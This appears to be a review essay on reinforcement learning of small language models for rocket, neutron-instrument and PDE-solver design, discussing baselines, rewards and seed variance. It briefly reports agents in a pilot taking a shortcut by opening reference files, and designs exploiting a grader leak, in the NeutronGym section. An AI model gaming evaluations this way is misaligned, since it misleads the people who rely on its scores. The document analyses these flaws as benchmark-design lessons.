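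Failing this test wouldn't prove that a 7-billion-parameter model can't learn rocket design, because nothing in the training would have required it to use the target. A fuller experiment would vary the altitudes, landing points, winds and motor lists during training, then give the specialist and the generalists one attempt each at combinations not in the training set. It should also include a no-model baseline that looks up the best design found for the most similar training problem, because a specialist that cannot beat this baseline has only memorised designs.

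Simonds also did not test whether the specialist could revise a design after seeing how it flew, as an engineer does. Simonds found that the generalists had trouble turning flight results into better designs, and argues that reinforcement learning addresses this weakness. But the specialist never read a flight result during training, which only used the scores to update its weights between attempts.

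### Thousands of simulations against thirty

At 64 designs per step, the specialist had about 3,200 attempts at the altitude task and 5,400 at the landing task. The human had 10, and each generalist had 10 to 30 per run. A comparison of their ability to find the best rocket should give them all the same number of attempts.

It is hard to guess how the generalists would have done with thousands of attempts. Claude gained less than a point between its ninth round and its thirtieth, which suggests that it was close to its limit. But *Frontier-Eng* tested eight frontier models and found that improvements became rarer roughly in proportion to the number of rounds so far. At that rate, each tenfold increase in attempts yields roughly the same number of improvements, though the improvements keep getting smaller. Claude was only 4.25 points behind, and going from 30 attempts to 3,200 is about two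 tenfold increases, so it might have caught up. Keeping 3,200 old designs in the prompt would be impractical, though, and Claude would have needed a search program to choose which ones to show it.

A fair comparison would also include the untrained Qwen model with the same number of attempts, to separate the effect of training from that of repeated sampling. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran this control with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model too large to count as small. They compared a training run of 25,600 attempts with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model with its weights fixed. The benefit of training varied widely. In a contest to write fast code for graphics chips, the best program from training ran in 1,161 microseconds on one chip, compared with 5,390 for the best from sampling. On a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, sampling alone beat the previous record, and training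 did slightly better.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on some of the mathematics problems. With the same number of attempts, it beat the fixed gpt-oss-120b on two inequalities and lost to it on the Erdős problem. So training on a single problem can sometimes make up for a roughly fifteenfold difference in size, even with equal budgets. We can't tell from the rocket study whether training made up for a difference in size there.

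The evaluation also leaves out a classical optimizer, which would adjust the 28 settings directly. Ding and Do made that comparison for neutron instruments. Here it would also give some idea of how good a score of 79.98 is. A $300 rocket that reached exactly 3,048 m and landed on the pad at 5 m/s would score 92.5, but it is unclear whether the listed motors and materials allow such a rocket.

Simonds argues that using a language model makes the search efficient. Reinforcement learning from scratch has to begin with random designs, while a language model can use some physics and engineering from its training to make informed changes. Simonds reports that about 3,000 simulations were enough to surpass the human on both tasks, orders of magnitude fewer than traditional reinforcement learning would need. This would matter most where each simulation takes a lot of computation.

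The general models' results support the first part of this argument, since Claude's first altitude design scored 63 with no training on the task. The small model's results support it less well, since it started at 19 on altitude and 2 on landing, so whatever it knew about rockets did not give it a good starting point. That knowledge may still have helped it improve quickly, but Simonds only estimated the cost of traditional reinforcement learning and did not run it for comparison. Traditional reinforcement learning is also a weak baseline for a problem with 28 settings and a fast simulator, where an engineer would more likely try a classical optimizer first.

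### Newer generalists and real flights

Nobody seems to have published RocketBench scores for the large general models of 2026. The nearest substitute is Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* (2026), which uses Kerbal Space Program, a game in which players build rockets and fly them around a scaled-down solar system. A model has 120 hours to complete 30 missions in order, starting with a landing on the game's version of the Moon. It writes a file describing each craft and a Python program to fly it, and can make test flights and revise both. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.33% and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.50%. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11.83%.

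These are single campaigns, and landing on a moon in a game is a different problem from getting a rocket's apogee within a few metres of a target. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 27 missions in a row by building, testing and revising, which is roughly what Simonds found the generalists of early 2025 did badly. The specialist's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a current generalist, especially one allowed a similar number of simulations.

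Another way to deal with the weakness is to have separate programs do the numerical work instead of the language model. Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) do this in *RocketSmith*, citing the RocketBench results as a reason. Their system is a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the model calls programs that calculate stability, simulate the flight and estimate the mass of each part. They 3D-printed and launched four of the resulting rockets. All four flew stably, and two came back fit to fly again.

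*Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) reports that the rockets reached 80–84% of the apogees that the simulator, OpenRocket, had predicted. For two of the flights, matching the measurements requires drag coefficients of 0.84 and 0.76, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for a typical smooth commercial rocket. Surface finish, errors in the estimated mass and the weather on the day may all have contributed to the shortfall. RocketPy has predicted documented flights more accurately, but those rockets were not RocketBench designs. Simonds also found that small changes to a design sometimes had disproportionately large effects on the flight, so the performance of a rocket tuned closely to the simulator may be fragile. Under the altitude reward, a rocket designed for exactly 3,048 m that fell 18% short would lose 9 points, more than twice the specialist's lead over Claude.

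## Neutron instruments scored by ray tracing

In October 2026, Ding and Do of Oak Ridge National Laboratory published NeutronGym, which has held-out problems, a classical optimizer and equal budgets, all of which the rocket study lacked. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 11.3% to 76.7% on 300 held-out neutron beam design problems. Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, also solved 11.3% without this training. But two low-priced general models from the summer of 2026 solved 98% and 99% of the problems they attempted, with no training on the task.

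### Tracing neutrons through a design

Physicists study a material's structure by sending neutrons through it and recording how they scatter. The neutrons reach the sample through a guide, a long tube with mirrored walls. Willendrup and Lefmann (2020) write in *McStas (i)* that physicists now build few neutron instruments without first simulating them thoroughly.

McStas does this by sending out random rays from the source and following each one through the instrument. A typical source can emit 10¹⁵ neutrons a second, roughly ten times the number of rays a laptop can trace in a year. Each ray therefore stands for many neutrons and carries a weight *p*, in neutrons per second. If a mirror reflects 90% of the neutrons that hit it, the ray continues with 90% of its weight. The intensity at a detector and its statistical uncertainty are

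$$I = \sum_i p_i, \qquad \sigma(I) = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where the sums cover the rays that arrive. For *N* rays of equal weight, the relative uncertainty is 1/√*N*, which is 4.5% for 500 rays and 1% for 10,000.

Tracing is fast, but preparing each run is slow. A fast PC typically traces 500,000 neutron histories per second, according to McStas's website. The standard program spends about 2.4 seconds before every run translating the instrument file into C and compiling it. Ding and Do instead compile each family of problems once, after which a run with 100,000 rays takes 33 milliseconds.

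The model works only through NeutronGym's 22 tools and has no command-line access. It can build and run a design, look up any of McStas's 374 components, scan a single parameter or call a classical optimizer.

In the main training task, guide match, the layout stays fixed and the model chooses only the guide's entrance width, its exit width and the quality of its mirror coating, *m*. Ding and Do simulate a hidden design and record the beam's size at the sample and its divergence (how widely the neutrons' directions spread). The model sees these two measurements and must find a design that matches both within 5%. It has ten turns, so it can try a design, read the measurements and make corrections, which the rocket specialist could not do in training.

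One of the held-out problems has a 15.3-metre guide, neutrons with a wavelength of 5.38 ångströms and a sample 84 cm beyond the guide's exit. The model starts from a baseline with a 5 cm entrance, a 3 cm exit and *m* = 2. The mirrors reflect neutrons up to an angle of roughly

$$0.099^\circ \times m \times \lambda$$

with the wavelength λ in ångströms, so the limit here is about 1.07°. A better coating lets steeper neutrons through and increases the divergence, but a more divergent beam also spreads further on its way to the sample. Narrowing the exit makes the beam smaller as it leaves, but in a tapering guide each reflection makes the neutrons' angles steeper. A change that corrects one measurement therefore tends to upset the other.

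### Four levels of reward

The first three levels check that the design works at all. At level one, a program checks that the model has set the right parameters to values within their bounds. At level two, a short simulation must finish. At level three, a full simulation must put at least 500 rays on the detector. Each level is worth 0.25.

Level four scores the physics. Once a design has passed level three, its total reward is

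$$R = 0.75 + 0.25\,\min(r, 2), \qquad r = \frac{0.05}{\text{worst relative error}}$$

and the design passes if *r* is above 1.

In an invented problem, the targets are 1.00 cm for beam size and 0.40° for divergence. The model's first design produces 1.10 cm and 0.41°, so it misses by 10% and 2.5%. Only the larger error counts, so *r* is 0.5, the reward is 0.875 and the design fails. If the model then adjusts the widths and gets 1.04 cm and 0.41°, the worst error is 4%, *r* is 1.25, the reward is 1.0625 and the design passes. Further improvement raises the reward until the worst error reaches 2.5%, where the reward is at its maximum of 1.25. A design with a 12 cm exit would receive no reward, because it breaks the 9 cm limit at level one.

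The reward is fairly flat far from the target. A design that misses by 50% earns 0.775 and one that misses by 20% earns 0.8125. GRPO can still turn this small difference into a full-sized update, which would be risky if the scores were noisy. Ding and Do fix the simulation's random seed for each problem, so the same design always gets the same score.

A fixed seed also has a drawback, because a design can pass by luck on one particular set of rays. Ding and Do simulated the trained model's 230 passing designs again with three fresh seeds. About 80% passed every time, and 5% failed every time. Most of the failures were close to the 5% limit, so the failing designs were usually only slightly off.

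### A 98.7% success that a copying rule nearly equalled

Guide match replaced an earlier task in which a guide had to deliver as many neutrons as possible to the sample without exceeding limits on exit width and divergence. The prompt stated both limits, and the best designs went right up to them, so a rule that copied the two numbers from the prompt, with no language model, solved 96.3% of the problems. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B from 18.0% to 98.7% on this task, well above the untrained Qwen3-32B's 77.3%, but the trained model did little better than the rule. On 150 problems that both attempted, the model solved 149 and the rule solved 147.

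The model may well have learned the same rule. Its gain of 80 points was real, but a few lines of code do nearly as well, so there is no reason to call it skill in design. The small model beat a larger one and solved almost everything, so without the rule for comparison, this would have looked like a much better result than the one Ding and Do eventually published.

They had already found simpler shortcuts. In one early version, the baseline was so poor that untrained models beat the targets on 80–93% of problems. In two other versions, a single fixed design solved about half of the held-out problems.

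The simulator also gave high scores to designs that were useless as instruments. One family of tasks required more scattered neutrons on a detector behind a beamstop, a block that catches neutrons passing straight through the sample. Fully opening two pinholes let the direct beam leak around the beamstop, and the grader counted the leak as signal. One such design scored nearly 12,000 times its target. Ding and Do found that 22 of 35 designs their own search had stored as the best available relied on this leak. An upper limit on the width of the detected pattern could not catch it, since the leaking beam makes the pattern narrower, so they added a check of the geometry instead.

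For the two families that reward intensity, physics provides another check. Mirrors and pinholes cannot make a beam denser in position and direction than it was at the source, so the intensity at a detector can be at most

$$I \le \Phi\,A\,\Omega\,\Delta\lambda$$

where Φ is the brilliance of the source, *A* the detector's area, Ω the range of directions it accepts and Δλ the range of wavelengths. NeutronGym rejects any design more than 10% above this limit. The margin allows for approximations and noise in the simulation. Matching tasks don't need the check, because a beam that is too bright wins nothing there.

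In a pilot test where agents had to rebuild published instruments, agents in four of seven runs took a shortcut by opening the reference file with tools they were allowed to use. Ding and Do disabled those tools for the scored runs and used a program to search every transcript for leaks. They also altered some of the instruments so that a memorised file would fail.

### The admission gate

After these failures, Ding and Do began to test each family of problems with baselines that use no model before using the family for training. The baselines are fixed designs, rules that use numbers from the prompt, and each problem's known solution applied to every other problem. They reject the family if the supplied baseline design solves any problem, if a copying rule works, or if the best fixed design might solve more than 20% of the problems.

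These tests use a sample of problems, so a fixed design's true success rate might be higher than its measured rate. In the SANS match family, the best fixed design solved 12.7% of 150 problems. The upper 95% confidence bound on its true rate is 18.0%, which is 2 points below the limit for admitting the family. In guide match, the best fixed design solved 4.0%, with an upper bound of 7.7%.

The search for the best fixed design has to be thorough as well. On an early family, Ding and Do tried five values of each parameter and found no design that solved more than 12%. A design with parameter values between those solved 51%.

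Ding and Do treat rules that use real physics differently. On guide match, a formula that works backwards from the targets to a design solves 27.7% of problems. They report this beside the trained model's score but don't count it against the task, because the task is meant to test knowledge of the optics.

The gate can detect a single design that solves many problems, but it still cannot detect a whole class of designs that does. A family of curved-guide problems passed the gate, with the best fixed design solving only 10.7% of them. But in a quarter of the problems the hidden design had not filtered the beam at all, so any sufficiently transparent guide would match it. The researchers noticed because the trained model's 141 successes contained only 42 different designs. On guide match, 225 of the 230 passing designs were distinct, which rules out the explanation that the model had memorised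 one good answer, as was feared of the rocket specialist.

Tests like this take little effort to run, and tool-use benchmarks outside science need them too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the right response to some requests is to change nothing. A newer benchmark, *MultiVerse* (2026), includes the same check, and the do-nothing agent passes none of 397 tasks.

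### Training and results

Before training Qwen3-8B, Ding and Do had it attempt 300 training problems and saved every point at which it had to act, including those in failed attempts. For each update, the model wrote eight possible actions at each of eight saved points, NeutronGym scored them, and GRPO adjusted a LoRA adapter. Training therefore scored actions individually, although the final test is a dialogue of up to ten turns.

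The run took 220 updates and about 3.5 hours on one A100 graphics card. Simulating its 14,080 actions takes under eight minutes on one processor core, so nearly all of the time went into the language model. Recompiling the instrument for every action would have added more than nine hours on a single core.

Three more families use the same method. SANS match concerns small-angle neutron scattering, where two pinholes shape a narrow beam. In the chopper family, the model sets spinning discs that let through only neutrons of certain speeds. In the bender family, it sets a curved guide that filters out short wavelengths.

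| Family | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-32B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Best fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide match | 11.3% | 11.3% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| SANS match | 26.0% | 29.0% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Chopper | 2.0% | 12.0% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Bender | 23.0% | 43.7% | 75.7% | 8.0% |

(The Qwen3-32B figures in the last three rows follow from Ding and Do's counts of which problems only one of the two models solved.)

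Only guide match has a second training run, which used a different random seed and reached 69.0%. The large gain there is therefore fairly secure, though its exact size is uncertain. Each of the other three results comes from a single run.

The two guide-match runs also solved rather different problems. Both passed or both failed on 68% of the problems, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Most failures therefore don't come from a fixed set of problems that an 8-billion-parameter model can't solve. Trying both trained models on every problem would have solved about 89%, using up to twice the compute.

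The comparison with Qwen3-32B is less impressive than it looks. Ding and Do turned off the mode in which Qwen models reason in writing before acting, and never ran the 32-billion-parameter model with it on. They also set the tolerances based on how the untrained Qwen3-8B performed. On SANS match, it passed 45.3% of problems at a tolerance of 3%, 24.7% at 1.5% and 18.0% at 1%, and they chose 1.5%. This is a sensible way to build a training task, because it gives the model some successes to learn from and leaves room to improve. But it also makes the tasks unusually well suited to training the small model, and an engineer can't usually choose the tolerance.

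### Generalists without training

Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 of the first 100 held-out guide-match problems, and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 98. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 76 of the same 100. Training closed about 75% of the gap to these generalists, using the "gap closed" measure defined at the start, or 66% based on the weaker of the two runs. For code that solves differential equations, by contrast, a small trained model outperformed a frontier model.

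Neither generalist was the best available. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 as a lower-priced model with performance close to that of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026). Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash three weeks later, and Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) describes it as a faster and cheaper successor to an earlier Flash model. In Ding and Do's test, both generalists cost less than ten cents a problem.

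The difference in skill may also be larger than 22 points, because the specialist already solves 99% of problems at a 5% tolerance and could barely score higher. When Ding and Do tightened the tolerance to 2%, the specialist passed 67.0% and the untrained model 3.7%, but they give no scores for the generalists at that setting.

The same generalists were much weaker when they had to build a whole instrument. Sonnet 5 did best at reconstructing published instruments from their specifications, and it succeeded on seven of 16 when it wrote the complete file in one go. Ding and Do did not test the specialist on those tasks. Its training didn't cover choosing or placing components, so there is little reason to expect it to do well.

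### What the specialist learned

Ding and Do tried three classical optimizers, and the best did far worse than the specialist when given the same ten simulations per problem. That optimizer, coordinate descent, changes one parameter at a time and keeps the changes that help. It solved 13.3% of guide-match problems when starting from the baseline design and 14.3% when starting from a random design. With 30 simulations, it solved 73.7%.

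The starting design makes a great difference to coordinate descent. When the optics formula supplied that design, coordinate descent with ten simulations solved 81.0% of tasks. Since the specialist solved 76.7% without the formula, Ding and Do argue that it recovered the relevant physics from the reward alone. It certainly learned something about how the parameters affect the beam. But it never passed on its first turn and always needed measurements to correct its design, so it had not learned to calculate the answer outright.

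The claim that the model matches an optimizer with the formula is weaker. The difference between the model's 76.7% and the optimizer's 81.0% could easily be chance. But the other training run scored 69.0%, and that 12-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 300 problems. That run also scored slightly below the optimizer that had 30 simulations and no formula.

The optimizer is the obvious choice for someone who just wants a guide designed. Its 20 extra simulations take about two-thirds of a second, while training the specialist takes 3.5 hours. Somebody does have to specify which numbers the optimizer should adjust and what it should aim for, whereas the specialist reads the task sheet and makes its own tool calls. But that setup is a small job in a family where every task has the same three parameters.

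Classical search outperformed the generalists on one scored task. The models had to improve a baseline instrument, getting at least 80% of the way to the best design a classical optimizer had found. All seven models in the benchmark failed.

The specialist's skill generalises somewhat beyond its training problems. It trained on guides 6 to 12 metres long but scored 76.7% on the main test, where the guides were 12.5 to 16 metres long. On another 150 problems that Ding and Do class as outside the training ranges, it solved 45.3%, compared with 17.3% for the untrained model. This 28-point gain is still useful, but it is less than half the gain on the main test.

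The specialist also did better on the old guide task, which the copying rule could solve, without being trained on it. It scored 34.0%, compared with 18.0% for the untrained model, and NeutronGym rejected 20 of its designs before simulation, down from 73. The specialist seems to have learned to propose valid designs and refine them, which helps on related tasks. It did not discover the copying rule, or it would have scored far higher.

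### Taking away partial credit

Ding and Do repeated the guide-match training but changed only the reward, which the model now received only if it passed. The model reached 16.7%, compared with 76.7% with the original reward, and barely better than the 11.3% it scored before training.

The reason is that the model can learn from a group of eight attempts only when their rewards differ, which rarely happened with pass/fail rewards. In a typical update, rewards differed in five to seven of the eight groups with partial credit, compared with a median of 0.33 groups, or about 4%, with pass/fail rewards. By Bay and Yearick's formula for unanimous groups, 4% is what to expect if each action succeeds about one time in 200, assuming all decision points are equally hard, which they surely aren't. The untrained model solves 11.3% of problems only because it gets ten turns at each, whereas training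 uses single actions, which rarely succeed.

The experiment removed the credit for reaching each level and the credit for closeness together, so it can't show which mattered more. Closeness probably did, because every test run of the untrained model already reached level three, and the whole improvement from training came from matching the targets better. Ding and Do ran the pass/fail version only once, but the 60-point gap is much larger than the 8 points between the two full runs.

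The training reward kept rising even when the model was getting worse, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. On held-out problems, the model scored 50.0% after 120 updates, 73.0% after 220 and 56.7% after 340. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score brings a smaller problem, because that score is partly luck and tends to overstate the model's accuracy. The chosen SANS-match model scored 51.0% on the problems used to choose it and 44.3% on fresh ones.

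### Imitating its own successes

Before turning to reinforcement learning, Ding and Do tried supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on its own successful attempts. On an early version of the guide task, its success rate fell from 40.3% to 31.3%. Of the problems that only one of the two models solved, the original solved 47 and the fine-tuned one 20, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning also made the model worse in two runs on a scattering task, from 31.0% to 27.0% in one and from 8.3% to 1.0% in the other, which had harder targets. In a further run on the guide task, they trained only on the turns that passed, and the model scored 52.3%, the same as a single fixed design.

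The four disappointing runs are weaker evidence against self-imitation than they might seem, because all of them used task versions that Ding and Do later repaired or dropped. At the time, NeutronGym also gave the model its score as a fraction of the target but labelled it as relative to the baseline, so a design that beat the baseline but fell short of the target would look worse than the baseline. Ding and Do fixed this in September 2026 but did not repeat the imitation runs.

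Fine-tuning on successful attempts has also worked for others. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train agents. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), two rounds of it raised an agent's score from 69.5% to 74.5% in streaming use and from 51.5% to 68.5% in turn-based use. FutureHouse's cloning and literature agents also learned mainly this way.

The amount of fine-tuning may determine whether it helps. *T²PO* (2026) fine-tunes a Qwen3 model for one pass on its own best attempts to prepare it for reinforcement learning. This reduces malformed actions and makes the later training more stable, but too much fine-tuning damages the model's reasoning. Ding and Do made two passes, and they never tried a light round of imitation followed by reinforcement learning on guide match, so their results aren't evidence against that combination.

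### When only the seed changes

The most worrying result for the method came from training one model on several families at once. Ding and Do trained a single adapter on the pooled decision points from guide match, SANS match and the chopper task. It scored 55.0% on the chopper problems, better than the chopper specialist. When they repeated the run and changed only the random seed, it scored 2.3% on the chopper problems, practically the same as the untrained model, and its guide match score fell from 67.7% to 34.0%.

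A single model trained on all four families, with the same total number of updates as one specialist, scored between 43% and 64% on each. One small model can therefore learn several narrow tasks with no more updates than a specialist needs for one. But Ding and Do trained this model only once, so its result might be just as fragile. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the specialists for SANS match, the chopper and the bender.

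Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, found a similar split in a simpler setting. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to combine given numbers into a target number. Over four seeds, it scored 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7%, so the average of 26.4% is far from the score of any single run. When they started with mostly easy problems and gradually moved to harder ones, the worst seed scored 19.2%. When they also adjusted the pace to the model's progress, every seed scored at least 25.1%.

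Some training varies much less from seed to seed. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of a small model that learns to locate items on a computer screen, and the runs' scores differ by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. All three runs started from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. The seed may have mattered so little because a model that often succeeds at the start gets a useful signal from more of its groups of attempts.

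Ding and Do's failed run showed this kind of warning sign. In the second stage of training, only 2.1 of every eight groups contained different rewards, compared with about 4.5 in the run that worked. The problem was not visible in the reward curve, because the average reward stayed around 0.8 throughout.

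## Programs that solve differential equations

Three months before NeutronGym appeared, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues at MIT reported small models that did beat a frontier model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), they trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write programs that solve differential equations. On the equations used in training, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 68% of attempts and the 14-billion-parameter model on 89%, compared with 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. However, the general models could not run their code before submitting it, and the grading probably marked some of their correct programs as wrong.

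### How a program can run and still be wrong

A partial differential equation relates how fast a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. In the heat equation, for example, each point of a metal rod warms or cools at a rate that depends on the temperatures next to it. Few such equations have a solution that anyone can write as a formula. A solver therefore divides the rod into points and time into short steps, and calculates each new temperature from the old ones:

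$$u_i^{\text{new}} = u_i + r\,(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1}), \qquad r = \frac{\nu\,\Delta t}{\Delta x^2}$$

Here ν measures how well the rod conducts heat, Δ*t* is the length of a time step and Δ*x* is the distance between points.

Suppose one point is at 1 degree and all the others are at 0. If *r* is 0.25, the hot point cools to 0.5 and its two neighbours warm to 0.25, which is sensible. If *r* is 1, the hot point goes to −1, then 3, then −7 over three steps. The program runs without crashing and returns ordinary numbers in the right shape, but they are meaningless. This method is stable only if *r* is at most 0.5.

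The limit can be severe. In one training problem, with 64 points and strong diffusion, it allows steps of about 0.000024, while the prompt specifies output at intervals of 0.02. A program that used this method and stepped straight from one output time to the next would take steps about 800 times too long. Other mistakes are harder to see, because a program may blur a sharp front or mishandle the edge of the region and still produce a plausible curve.

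### A bank of 71 solvers

The prompt gives the equation, the region, and the inputs and outputs of a Python function, but not the numerical method. The model writes the function in one go. A verifier then runs it on hidden cases with various starting conditions, coefficients and grids.

The untrained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models never succeeded, and only 6% and 17% of their programs produced valid output, so reinforcement learning would have had very little to reward. Cai and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on 2,048 examples from a bank of 71 solvers that covered all eight training equations. The solvers are a little less varied than their number suggests. All eight for Darcy flow (the seepage of fluid through porous ground) set up the same algebraic equations and differ only in how they solve them, and two of the shallow-water solvers have different names but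 the same description.

The next training stage used GRPO on 512 problems. The model made 50 passes through them and wrote eight programs per problem on each pass, or about 205,000 programs in total. Each training run took one to two days on eight H200 graphics cards, or roughly 190 to 380 card-hours, compared with 3.5 card-hours for the neutron specialist.

### A reward that falls with the error

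The reward multiplies three factors:

$$R = V \times e^{-E/0.05} \times e^{-M/2}$$

*V* is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. *E* is the relative error against a hidden reference solution.

*M*, the residual mismatch, is the relative difference between the program's residual and the reference's. To find the program's residual, the verifier substitutes its solution into the equation and measures how far the two sides are from balancing. *M* compares this with the reference's residual, rather than with zero, because the reference is also an approximation on a grid and leaves a small residual. If the reference's residual is 0.010 and the program's is 0.015, *M* is 0.5.

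Four invented attempts at the same problem show how the reward works. The last two columns give the GRPO advantage with this reward and with a reward for validity alone:

| Program | *E* | *M* | Reward | Advantage | Advantage, validity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1 | 0.779 | +1.61 | +0.58 |
| B | 5% | 0.5 | 0.287 | +0.06 | +0.58 |
| C | 20% | 1.0 | 0.011 | −0.82 | +0.58 |
| D | crashes | | 0 | −0.85 | −1.73 |

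Training with the full reward discourages program C almost as much as the program that crashed, whereas rewarding only validity would encourage C as strongly as program A.

Cai and colleagues justify the exponential by imagining a pass/fail test whose tolerance varies at random. If the tolerance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%, a program with an error of 1% passes 82% of the time, and this pass rate is the second factor in the formula. A random tolerance suits a set of equations that share no natural tolerance.

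Unlike the level-based reward for neutron instruments, this reward gives no fixed credit for valid output. It distinguishes well between good programs, since cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% raises the second factor from 0.82 to 0.98. But a program with an error of 50% earns almost no reward, which is another reason to start with imitation.

### Results on the eight training equations

An attempt succeeds if its error is at most 1%. The table gives the success rates per attempt, or pass@1:

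| Equation | Trained 3B | Trained 7B | Trained 14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection (transport by a steady flow) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Burgers (steepening waves) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Darcy flow | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion–sorption (a chemical spreading through soil) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
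| Reaction–diffusion, one dimension | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Reaction–diffusion, two dimensions | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shallow water (a dam break) | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

The large open models did no better than Claude. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.23, GPT-OSS-120B 0.21, Qwen3-Coder-480B 0.12, Llama 405B 0.07, and Llama 70B 0.04.

Each model wrote only eight programs per equation, so 0.62 means five programs out of eight. The five-point difference between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models could easily be due to chance, but the specialists' lead over Claude is far too large to be.

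The trained 7-billion-parameter model leads Claude because its valid results were more often accurate. About 85% of them were accurate to within 1%, compared with 30% of Claude's. The two models' programs produced valid output at nearly the same rate, 80% of the time for the trained model and 81% for Claude.

Navier–Stokes is the exception among the equations. Its solver has to correct the pressure at every step so that fluid neither piles up nor vanishes anywhere. None of the programs from the two smaller specialists did this. Cai and colleagues suggest that the problem needs a larger model, which is plausible, although they report only one training run for each size. GPT-OSS-120B, a generalist, solved every Navier–Stokes case with one of its eight programs.

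### What the specialists had already seen

A solver takes the coefficients, the grid and the starting conditions as inputs, so one good program can handle every held-out case of its equation. The obvious baseline without a model is therefore a lookup table that identifies which of the eight equations is in the prompt and returns the best solver for it from the bank. Cai and colleagues did not test one, but it would probably do at least as well as the specialists. Some of the programs they print closely follow entries in the bank. For example, the Darcy program solves its algebraic equations with the same method as one of the entries, and has the same fallback if that method fails.

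Some of the errors also look too small. The best Darcy programs from the 7-billion-parameter specialist differ from the reference by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Two different approximations on a grid of 32 by 32 points would disagree by far more, so the program and the reference must solve the same algebraic equations. Cai and colleagues don't name the solver behind each reference, but they describe the bank as "used for training and evaluation", so the specialist has almost certainly learned the numerical scheme used to grade it.

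This gave the specialists an advantage, because the Darcy prompt does not specify where the grid points lie. Many textbook programs put the outermost points on the boundary, where the solution is zero. The specialist's program divides the square into cells and sets the solution to zero one full cell width beyond the outermost cell centres. The real boundary is half a cell width from those centres, so the program solves the problem on a slightly larger square than the prompt describes.

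In a one-dimensional version with uniform ground and 32 points, the textbook program gives the exact solution, which differs from the result of the specialist's scheme by about 9% of the solution's range. If that scheme supplied the reference, the exact solution would fail the 1% test.

The generalists' results fit this explanation. All the Darcy programs from Claude and GPT-OSS-120B ran but none passed, and each model's best programs had the same typical error, 10.8%. Different mistakes by two unrelated models are unlikely to produce errors that match to three digits, so it is more likely that both wrote a standard scheme that treated the boundary differently from the reference.

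Diffusion–sorption shows a similar pattern, and both models miss by 5.35%. According to the paper's appendix, the concentration should level off at the right-hand end, so nothing flows out. But the specialist's program, which matches the reference to within 0.03%, holds the concentration just beyond that end close to zero, which lets the chemical drain away. If the prompt described the boundary as the appendix does, a program that followed the prompt would have failed.

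These conventions explain only part of the lead. On the other six equations, the 7-billion-parameter model still averages 0.65 and the 14-billion-parameter model 0.85, against 0.32 for Claude. The error cutoff also affects the scores. On advection, the best programs from four of the six generalists typically had errors of 1.32% to 1.34%, so many more of them would have passed with a slightly looser cutoff.

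### Ten equations outside the training set

Ten further equations test whether the specialists can write solvers they have not practised:

| Success rate on unseen equations | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, pass@1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 7B, pass@1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 14B, pass@1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 3B, pass@8 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
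| 7B, pass@8 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 14B, pass@8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Cai and colleagues did not run the generalists on these equations, so their results don't show that a specialist beats a generalist on equations other than the eight it trained on.

The 7-billion-parameter model can apply some of what it learned to one unseen equation, which describes a substance that drifts, spreads and grows at the same time. After training by imitation alone, none of the model's programs solved it. After reinforcement learning, about a quarter of its attempts succeeded. The best program seems to reuse the treatment of drift from the Burgers solvers and add terms for spreading and growth.

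The 7-billion-parameter model solved the one-dimensional reaction–diffusion equation on every attempt, but the heat equation on only 17% of attempts. The heat equation is the same equation without the reaction term, so anyone who understood the first solver could write the second by removing that term. Much of the model's skill therefore appears to be tied to the prompts it was trained on.

The 14-billion-parameter model also lost some abilities in training. Before training, it solved a two-dimensional equation for drift and spreading on 38% of attempts. Its success rate fell to 12% after imitation and to zero after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also removed its ability to solve two-dimensional advection problems. After imitation, at least one in eight of its programs had solved each of these problems.

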